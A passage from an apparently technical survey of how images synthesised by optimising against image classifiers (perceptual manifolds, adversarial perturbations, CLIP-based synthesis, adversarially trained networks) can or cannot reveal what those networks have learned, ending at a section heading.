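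The first estimate, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples spread out. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and in no others give a value of 10. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, the value is close to 1.

The second estimate uses each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest. On a surface with d dimensions, the share of samples whose ratio is below μ is 1 − μ^(−d). The median ratio is 1.41 with two dimensions and 1.0014 with 500, because in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so for large sets this method gives only a lower bound.

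| Network and images | Numbers per image | Participation ratio, real photographs | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold | Neighbour estimate, real photographs | Neighbour estimate, perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
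| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.8. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. For CLIP, they counted an image as a member if this cosine was at least 0.6.

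CLIP's perceptual manifold for a meaningless phrase, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", was as large as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. The size of the manifold therefore does not measure how much the network has learned about bedrooms.

CLIP's threshold of 0.6 limits what the comparison with photographs can show. Photographs that match a simple phrase usually score about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes nearly all ordinary photographs, and the samples come from far above CLIP's normal range of scores. The CIFAR-10 result does not have this problem, because ordinary networks often classify real photographs with at least 95% confidence.

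In the strict mathematical sense, every perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 has the full 3,072 dimensions. This is because a network's output varies continuously with the pixels, so an image with a probability of 0.95 stays above 0.9 after any small enough change in any direction. The participation ratio describes the spread of the samples, which depends partly on where the program starts. A million images of untouched random noise would have a measured ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. In an ordinary network, the program hardly has to change the noise to reach the target, so the samples keep nearly all their initial variation.

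The measurement shows that, for any class, a very small change to almost any image of static is enough to make the network fully confident that the image belongs to that class. It does not show what other images the network would confidently place in the class, because a program that starts from static and stops at its first success will return static whenever it can.

Networks also favour particular classes when the starting image is pure noise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave 1,000 noise images to several ImageNet networks. One labelled 98.9% of them "doormat", another labelled 99.3% "chain mail", and a third labelled 93.6% "prayer rug". They suggest that networks default to classes with simple repeating patterns when an image contains no evidence for anything else. A program that turns noise into a "cat" may therefore first have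 to remove evidence for a class such as "doormat".

### The same procedure on more robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the perceptual manifolds are so large that every image is near all of them. They illustrate this with a model in which a d-dimensional ellipsoid is placed at random in a D-dimensional space. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point, for a total of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, compared with 512 between two random images.

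If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have smaller perceptual manifolds that lie further from a random image. The test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. Robust accuracy in this ranking is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may shift each value by up to 8/255. Both predictions held. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise rose from nearly zero to about 600, an average shift of roughly 0.44 per value. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern.

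More samples were recognisable in networks with higher robust accuracy. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, no sample was recognisable, and participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. At 60%, the samples for dog and horse were recognisable, and their classes had ratios of 307 and 289. At 71%, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most other samples still looked like noise, even in the best networks. On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks had distinct textures and parts of objects.

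The correlation supports the geometric explanation less strongly than it appears to. The networks differ in design and training data as well as in robustness, and the two measured quantities come from the same procedure. The further the program has to move an image, the less of the starting noise remains, so a larger distance will tend to go with a smaller participation ratio even if the geometric explanation is wrong. Robust networks also typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so a set defined by a 90% threshold excludes many real photographs.

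The change in the samples is better evidence about perception visualizations. The sampling procedure was essentially the same for all the networks, apart from noise or momentum added where the optimisation would otherwise have failed. It was not biased towards smooth or natural pictures, yet it produced static from one network and an image of a horse from another. Most of that difference must come from the networks, so the static from an ordinary network is not merely a fault of the method.

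### One perturbation for many photographs

Several groups have nevertheless obtained recognisable patterns from ordinary networks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, introduced the single perturbation for many photographs that Akhtar and colleagues later developed further. They start with 256 random photographs, none of them from the target class, and a "seed" photograph that steers the result. The program then repeats these steps:

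1. Draw 31 of the photographs, add the seed, and apply the current perturbation to all 32.
2. Compute the gradient towards the target for each image, and average the gradients so that the seed counts as much as the other 31 together.
3. Combine the average with those from earlier steps. Check whether a step in the resulting direction or in the opposite one raises the target's average probability more, and take the better one.
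4. If the perturbation is longer than 10 in the L2 norm, shrink it to that length.

The first stage ends when the average probability of the target reaches 0.8. A change of length 10, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, shifts each value by about seven brightness levels out of 255.

In a second stage, the program concentrates the perturbation. It feeds the perturbation alone, without a photograph, through the network's convolutional layers and averages the last layer's activations into a coarse map. It then multiplies the perturbation by 5 wherever the map exceeds an automatically chosen threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere. The first stage then resumes, and the program repeats the concentration after every 50 steps, up to 300 steps.

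Patterns from VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet network, included the shapes of nails and centipedes. Three other ordinary networks also produced features of their target classes. Different seeds gave different patterns for the same class, and other networks often assigned the patterns to the intended class with high confidence. When the researchers covered a patch of every photograph with a uniform colour, the centipede features gathered around the patch. The researchers themselves judged how closely the patterns resembled the target classes, and they chose the threshold of 0.8 because the patterns looked clear at that value. Higher thresholds tended to give clearer patterns but took longer.

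The concentrating stage could turn a faint accidental resemblance into a strong one. In their longer study, Akhtar and colleagues also computed perturbations with no concentrating stage and no limit on length, continuing until every test photograph of one class received the label of another. Features of the target class appeared repeatedly across these perturbations too, so the concentrating stage seems to clean up a pattern that is already there.

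The same method showed that the perturbation needed to move images from one class to another depends on which class they start in. For the network MobileNet-V2, moving 95% of airship photographs to "school bus" took a perturbation of length 3,930, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Moving school buses to "airship" took 6,587. Before the images reached the target class, their most common label was usually some other means of transport. So a visualization that turns an airship into a bus is not the reverse of one that turns a bus into an airship, and neither is a picture of "bus" alone.

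### Averaging over networks

Another way to separate a pattern from noise is to compute the perturbation many times and take the mean. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suppose that the noise differs from network to network while the meaningful part is shared. Each network may also have learned only some of an object's features, so that combining networks fills in the gaps. They compute

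V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the perturbation that an attack finds for network i, and Nᵢⱼ is a small amount of random noise added to the photograph x. With m = 270 networks and n = 10 noisy copies, each final image is the mean of 2,700 perturbations.

The researchers did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes. Most of the attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as success. A perturbation for a single network looked like noise, but the averaged perturbations showed the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog, as a kind of negative. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the object's features, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. People who saw only these perturbations usually identified the object. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, picked the right class out of 20 for 38% to 56% of the averaged perturbations,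 depending on the attack, and for about 5% of the single-network perturbations, the rate expected from guessing.

The averaged perturbations also worked as attacks. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. When Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each perturbation value and set its size to 0.02, one of the attacks reduced accuracy to 13.2%. Random noise of the same size had no effect. Restricting the perturbation to the object reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, compared with 61% to 69% for the background, even though the background covered a larger area.

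Averaging perturbations across networks brings out what the networks have in common but removes details that matter to each one. In the 2022 paper by Menn and colleagues, perturbations computed for ResNet-50 alone looked like noise but reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbations reduced it to 13%. ResNet-50's perturbations left other networks at 63%, compared with 13% for the averaged ones. The noise that averaging removes is therefore part of what ResNet-50 in particular responds to, and these results do not show that the shared pattern is what misleads an individual network.

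Masking has another drawback as evidence about a learned concept, which is that the shape in the image comes from the photograph. A frog-shaped negative shows that the networks respond to the frog in that photograph, but the procedure does not have to produce a frog from what the networks have learned. Targeted attacks do have to produce the target class this way, but the findings from them are more limited. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged change gave the cat orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes. When the target for a hen was "cock", the hen gained a larger and redder comb. Menn and colleagues expect the changes from different networks to cancel out for very different classes, such as a cat and a car, because there are many ways to make one look like the other.

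Akhtar and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that the target's features became more pronounced in their perturbations as the two classes became more different. The two findings are compatible because one averages over photographs and the other over networks. A perturbation computed on one network for many photographs has to be a single change that works for all of them, but there is no reason to expect the perturbations computed separately on 270 networks for one photograph to match. If this explanation is right, some of the detail in a pattern from one network is particular to that network, even when other networks assign the pattern to the same class.

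Averaging can also introduce artifacts. When Menn and colleagues averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph but used only one network, a faint checkerboard appeared, and stronger noise made it more visible. When they left out the noise and averaged only over networks, the objects were still recognisable, although less distinct because there were only a tenth as many perturbations to average. Agreement among networks therefore explains the objects better than the added noise does.

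### Limiting the change inside the network

In *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell start from a different account of the noise. A small change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers of a deep network, so the cheapest way to alter the output is to exploit this growth. Their penalty on changes to the activations is meant to prevent this. They minimise

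(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, T is a negative target value (usually −2), and C⁽ˡ⁾ denotes the activations in layer l. The sum runs over a chosen range of layers. In most of the experiments λ′ was 10,000 and λ was 1, so the activation penalty had a much larger weight than the pixel penalty.

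The resulting perturbations are still invisible to people. The researchers display only the size of the perturbation at each pixel, usually after blurring, which gives a heat map rather than a picture of a class. In a test on 2,000 photographs, a box drawn around the strongest region failed to match the object 43% of the time with the penalty on activations and 46% without it. In another test, the strongest point fell on the right object 85.1% of the time with the penalty and 81.2% without it.

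The improvement was small. Even without the penalty, an ordinary adversarial perturbation indicated the object's position about as well as several established heat-map methods, one of which had an error rate of 48%. The perturbation looks like formless noise, but it therefore contains information about where the object is, and blurring alone reveals much of that information. It contains much less that a person could use to identify the object.

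Elliott and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with untrained values, layer by layer, starting at the output. The highlighted region spread to other objects and textured areas and eventually almost disappeared. If the map had come only from the photograph and the blurring, it would have stayed the same, so the localisation depends on what the network has learned.

### Optimising at several resolutions

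The most picture-like results come from Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They used CLIP, with no image generator and no further training. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single block of colour to the full 224 × 224 pixels:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) ).

Pᵣ is an r × r picture that the program enlarges to full size, and the tanh keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the components at once to raise the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and a phrase. At every step it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. It also averages over three versions of CLIP, although one is enough. After 100 steps, phrases such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" produced coherent scenes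 with a plume and a landscape. National flags were recognisable but imperfect.

Fort and Whitaker compared versions of the method to show what each part contributes. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Adding the shifted copies and the extra models produced some structure, but no coherent picture. Only the full method, which also uses the separate resolutions, produced a natural-looking image. The networks and the phrase were available throughout, so the naturalness depends on how the program searches for an image.

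They also report that the power in their images falls with the square of the spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the picture. Natural photographs have this property, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found equal power at all frequencies in samples from ordinary networks. But summing components of different resolutions favours such a spectrum by itself. The single colour in the 1 × 1 component affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient adds up contributions from all of them, while the gradient for a number in the finest component comes from one pixel. If the components include every whole-number resolution, even a pixel gradient of white noise would produce roughly the natural spectrum in the first step. The spectrum is therefore poor evidence that CLIP has learned the statistics of photographs.

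A random gradient would not produce a volcano for one phrase and a winter night in Cambridge for another, because the sum of resolutions is the same for every phrase and contains no information about either subject. Which objects appear, and much of their arrangement, must come from CLIP. Running the method on a network with random weights could further separate CLIP's contribution from that of the sum of resolutions, but Fort and Whitaker do not report this control.

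Some of their choices also remove things that CLIP responds to. For many images they added a second phrase, "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight, because the subject's name would otherwise tend to appear in the image as lettering. Other added phrases favoured the look of computer-rendered scenes. The results are more attractive, but a researcher studying what CLIP associates with "volcano" would want to see the lettering.

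### Whether the findings conflict

Static and recognisable pictures can belong to the same perceptual manifold. Fort and Whitaker write that the images corresponding to one set of CLIP's output numbers include both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. Fort also co-wrote the study that found the enormous perceptual manifolds. The same kind of network can classify static as a cat and guide a search to a recognisable cat.

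The kind of image produced depends on the method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that different restrictions give significantly different images, because a restriction in effect sets the space the program searches. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls such restrictions a "pre-interpretation" that makes the images readable.

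The methods in this section do not restrict the search with a model trained on photographs, so it is easier to separate what the network contributes from what the method contributes. Smoothing and coarse resolutions can produce soft edges, large shapes and a natural spectrum, but they cannot produce a tiger's stripes. Jalwana and colleagues excluded photographs of the target class, so the centipede features in their images cannot have come from the photographs. In both cases the network supplies the object's identity, though much of the picture's legibility comes from the method. Masking gives the weakest evidence of what the network has learned, because the photograph supplies the shape.

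The patterns support Akhtar and colleagues against the strongest claim of a mismatch with human vision, that an ordinary network's classes have nothing to do with the features people use. They do not contradict the mismatch that Salvatore and colleagues measured, because the images the network classifies as centipedes still include static. A person would say static is no example of a centipede at all, rather than a poor one, but an ordinary network's confidence does not reflect that difference.

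## Images from networks trained to resist adversarial perturbation

Using the same procedure that produced static from ordinary networks, Salvatore and colleagues obtained recognisable images of animals from some robust networks. Most robust networks are made by adversarial training, in which the training program perturbs each photograph to make the network misclassify it, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed photograph correctly.

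### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the labelled photographs as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each photograph with the highest loss the program can find within a perturbation budget ε:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where x is a photograph, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is about two brightness levels per value if spread evenly. One training step goes as follows:

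1. The program draws 256 photographs with their labels.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each photograph, and moves the photograph a distance of 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change is now longer than 0.5, it shrinks the change to that length. It repeats this seven times.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed photographs and the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

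The second item is nearly the same loop that makes a perception visualization, except that it moves the image away from the correct class instead of towards a chosen one. It adds seven gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

Using fewer attack steps in training saves time but can make the network's gradient unreliable. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss around a photograph departs from the gradient's linear prediction. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the largest departure was around 10 when training used one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. After training against a weak attack, a network's loss can be so uneven that an attack following the gradient misses adversarial examples that exist nearby. A perception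 visualization follows the same gradient, so the gradient would misdirect it too.

### Why the changes become visible

If small changes to an image do not affect a network's output, the program has to make large ones. These tend to look like something recognizable, though they could have been formless. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use an artificial problem to explain why.

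Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The many weak features each have a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.04, any one of them is nearly useless, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99.99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that depends on the weak features. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 can reverse the sign of their average, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Adversarial training against shifts of this size reduces the weights on the weak features to zero. The resulting classifier is right only 95% of the time, but no shift smaller than 1 affects it.

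For the first classifier, a program has to shift 10,000 features by 0.04 each to bring a typical input to the mid-point, and nobody would notice a shift that small in any one feature. For the second, it has to move the strong feature from 1 to 0. If the strong feature is a zebra's stripes and the weak ones are slight regularities in pixel values, the first perturbation looks like noise and the second removes the stripes.

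In this problem, no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unperturbed inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unperturbed inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. Real photographs may not divide as neatly into strong and weak features, but robust networks do usually lose accuracy.

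### The first recognisable images

Tsipras and colleagues also compared robust and ordinary networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". Without smoothing, the robust networks' input gradients followed edges and other visible features of the image, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise.

They then followed the gradient away from the correct class, with budgets far larger than those used in training. For the networks trained with an L2 budget, they raised it from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 1 to 40 on ImageNet. The images from ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the photograph, but those from robust networks could often pass for members of another class. Ordinary and robust networks had the same budget, so a larger budget doesn't explain why the robust networks' images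 were clearer.

Santurkar and colleagues generated images of chosen classes using a single ImageNet network, trained to resist perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. They changed each image in 60 steps of length 1 towards the target class, without smoothing or an image generator. They describe the resulting images as diverse and realistic, although the network classified only 45% of photographs correctly.

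Part of that realism comes from the starting images. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to shrunken photographs of the class and drew a random image from it, so the starting image already had colours and a rough layout typical of the class. In their other demonstration, they turned photographs of one class into another, so the features of the target class had to come from the network. The budget was 300, more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*), which was enough to replace the original completely.

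The robust network's images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure and worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when images are varied and another classifier labels them confidently. The robust network scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust network scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers as well, so the Inception Score probably overstates the images' quality.

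In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until its activations in a network's second-to-last layer matched those of another. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original, but with a robust network it came to resemble the other photograph. Matching the activations closely in the robust network required a change much larger than the perturbations it was trained to resist. The method also worked for photographs of classes that were not in the training data, so the robust network had learned visible features that were not specific to its own labels.

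Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to raise one activation at a time. In a robust network, the same recognisable feature appeared from different starting images, and it was also present in the test photographs that produced the highest values of that activation. The comparison with test photographs is especially useful because it connects the synthetic images to the network's response to real ones.

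### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples come from non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, the noise in the ordinary network's pictures may reflect patterns that help it classify images, and the robust network's pictures are not necessarily more correct.

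*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a new network only on adversarial examples, and it performed well on the original, unperturbed test photographs. The essay illustrates the design with birds perturbed until a network classifies them as bicycles, and bicycles perturbed until it classifies them as birds, with each picture labeled as that network classified it. A person who learned from these pictures would call every bird a bicycle, but the new network labels real birds and bicycles correctly. It must therefore have learned from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

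A visualization that looks like noise can therefore accurately show a feature that distinguishes bicycles from birds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that such features are more than accidents of one training set. It suggests that people may miss them because human vision is not acute enough, or because the patterns are spread over the whole image.

Some noise has a different explanation. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million test points, but its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too short or too long, so it misclassified some other points on the spheres. Distance from the centre is the only feature in this problem, so a perturbation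 that fools the network exploits a mistake about that distance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. Some of the noise could then be interference between features instead of a pattern in the photographs.

A single noise-like image is not enough to tell which explanation applies. Training a new network on many such perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues did, can at least show whether the perturbations contain information about real photographs.

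### Yin's "learned concepts"

*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) uses targeted perturbation to visualise what a classifier has learned about each class. Following Santurkar and colleagues, Yin draws a blurry starting image for the class, then perturbs it towards that class with a limit large enough for the classifier to reach high confidence. Yin calls the results the classifier's "learned concepts" and compares two kinds of robust classifier on CIFAR-10.

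One classifier is a single network with a softmax output and adversarial training. The other, which Yin calls generative, consists of ten smaller networks, one per class. The "cat" network is trained to give high scores to photographs of cats and low scores to photographs of everything else, even after an attacker has perturbed the non-cat photographs by up to 0.3 to raise their cat score. In effect, its training uses unconvincing perception visualizations of cats as examples of non-cats. To classify an image, the generative classifier makes a small correction to each network's score and chooses the class with the highest result.

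| | Generative classifier | Softmax classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.5 | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| FID, blurry start, 7 steps | 50.4 | 61.8 |
| FID, blurry start, 10 steps | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| FID, photograph start, 7 steps | 37.9 | 43.7 |
| FID, photograph start, 10 steps | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The generative classifier's images were closer to the training photographs in every comparison. Yin suggests that the generative classifier captures the appearance of each class better, whereas a softmax classifier models the boundaries between classes. The two classifiers differed in design and in the perturbation budget used in training (0.3 and 0.5), so the results do not isolate the effect of the generative approach. Three extra steps made both classifiers' images less like real photographs. FID measures how closely images resemble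 photographs, not how accurately they show what the classifier learned, so if a classifier relied on a faint texture, an accurate picture of that texture would score poorly.

### Recognisable images without adversarial training

Classifiers made robust without adversarial training can also produce such images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. Gradients that look meaningful to people are usually called "perceptually aligned gradients". Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients, and the classifiers became more robust.

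*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) uses several resolutions inside the classifier, and preceded Fort's work on the multi-resolution image synthesis described earlier. The network classifies a stack of copies of the same picture at different resolutions, each with random shifts and noise. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the output from dog to car leaves mostly dog-like features in those layers. An attack must therefore change all the resolutions and layers consistently, and the perturbations become interpretable without adversarial training.

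As in Fort's image synthesis, some of this clarity comes from the coarse resolutions rather than from what the network has learned. Interpretable attack images also don't guarantee that a network is robust. Zhang and colleagues reported in a later evaluation that stronger attacks removed most of the protection Fort had measured.

### Explanations of the meaningful gradients

*MAGIC* (2022), a study of image synthesis, contrasts two early conjectures about what adversarial training does. According to the paper, Engstrom and colleagues proposed that it makes the network learn higher-level features, from which one can reconstruct the image, while Kim and colleagues proposed that it keeps the gradient close to the set of real images.

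Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned the second idea into a theory. Real photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Near any photograph, a few directions lead along the surface to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off it. If u is a small amount of random noise with variance σ² in each direction, the output f changes by about ∇f · u. The average squared change is then σ²‖∇f‖² for noise in all directions, and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for noise that only leads off the surface. The ratio,

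‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. Being insensitive to off-manifold noise and having a gradient that points along the manifold are therefore the same property. The property is far from automatic. If the surface had 20 dimensions out of 3,072, a gradient in a random direction would have less than 1% of its squared length along it.

Srinivas and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that robust training can reduce sensitivity more in some directions than in others, even though it penalises sensitivity in all of them. Their reasoning is that a network must respond to differences between real photographs to label them correctly, but does not need to respond to off-manifold changes. Training can therefore remove sensitivity to off-manifold changes without making the labels less accurate.

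They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger training reduced off-manifold sensitivity and at first left on-manifold sensitivity almost unchanged. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

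Srinivas and colleagues also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The similarity was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness, so the most robust network does not necessarily give the clearest pictures.

In this theory, robust training mostly removes sensitivity with no predictive value, whereas Ilyas and colleagues argue that it also removes patterns that predict the label. The autoencoder may hide some of this disagreement, because faint patterns that it fails to rebuild count as off-manifold even if they occur in real photographs. The drop in accuracy suggests that strong robust training, at least, removes useful information.

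More recently, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explained how adversarial training affects the distribution of the gradient over the pixels in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They treat adversarial training as roughly a penalty on the size of the gradient. With an L∞ budget, that size is the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. A gradient of L2 length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it is concentrated on one pixel value and 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000, so the penalty favours sparse gradients, in which most entries are close to zero. They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of many examples and a shrinking budget.

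Their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with the theory. L∞ training made the gradients sparser, even at small budgets that hardly affected accuracy. L2 training did not increase sparsity by the measure they used for that comparison. But Santurkar and Engstrom and their colleagues got their recognisable images from networks trained with L2 budgets, so sparsity cannot be the general reason such images are recognisable.

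Part of the contrast may also come from how little ordinary training constrains a network's gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities the same. That doesn't affect the gaps between logits, but the slope of a gap can also change a lot while its value barely changes. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a gap changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1. Adversarial training limits how much the gradients can vary in these ways, because it computes the loss at images that it finds by following the gradient. Some of the noise in an ordinary network's visualization may therefore have little to do with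 how the network classifies photographs.

### Evidence about a different network

The main objection to using robust networks is that adversarial training changes what the network learns, so a picture from the robust version is evidence only about that version, even when the goal is to understand the ordinary network. In the artificial problem above, the robust classifier ignores the features the ordinary one relies on.

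Tsipras and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results that show how much two networks of the same design can differ. The ordinary network classified 92.2% of unperturbed images correctly.

| L2 budget in training and attack | Robust network, unperturbed images | Robust network, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 91.8% | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| 0.31 | 88.4% | 68.7% | 8.8% |
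| 1.25 | 75.8% | 39.8% | 3.3% |

One possible answer is to use a very small training budget. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that this is enough to produce interpretable features, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. However, two networks with similar accuracy may use different features. At a budget of 0.08, the two networks in the table differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on unperturbed images but by 39 points under attack.

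The choice of norm can change which concept a network appears to have learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks to tell horses from zebras. With perturbations limited by L2 norm, changing the images plausibly turned one animal into the other by altering features such as stripes. With perturbations limited by L∞ norm, the network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected. Blue sky is visible to people but is still a shortcut, so robust training does not ensure that a network learns the concept people mean. The sky might also help an ordinary network trained on the same photographs, but images made with the robust network cannot show whether the ordinary one uses it.

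Measurements by Paiton and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training method affected the distance and curvature of decision boundaries much more than network design or accuracy did. For photographs from most classes, adversarial training also made the nearby classes more varied and more evenly spread. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that the nearest class is less informative about what the photograph shows. So when a program pushes an image away from its label, the class that a robust network reaches is weaker evidence of which classes the network treats as similar.

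The resemblance to human vision is also partly built in. Engstrom and colleagues describe the perturbation budget used in training as a way to impose a human assumption, since they select perturbations that people ignore and train the network to ignore them too. Recognisable pictures show that the effect extends far beyond that budget, which is a substantial finding, but they do not show that networks develop human-like features on their own.

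Some researchers use robust networks as tools rather than as objects of study. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the gradients of a robust network to steer an image generator toward better pictures. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains a separate classifier and uses robust networks only to measure the distance between images. The output being explained comes from that classifier, but the robust networks influence which of the many possible changes to the image the method finds. A readable shape in the result may therefore reflect their features as well as the classifier's.

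The objection does not apply when the robust network is the one in use. Its images are then direct evidence about the classifier that makes the decisions, including any mistakes it makes, such as classifying blue sky as a horse.

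## What changes between the mid-point and full confidence

Most of the recognisable images from robust networks came from programs that continued well past the decision boundary. Had they stopped at the boundary, the images might have shown the same features more faintly, or different features. In a linear classifier, the image at the boundary and the one past it differ only in contrast, but in a deep network they can also differ in content. The evidence on this comes from other studies, most of which make visual counterfactuals, realistic edits of a picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. These studies use an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so their results apply to perception visualizations only by analogy.

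### What a fair comparison needs

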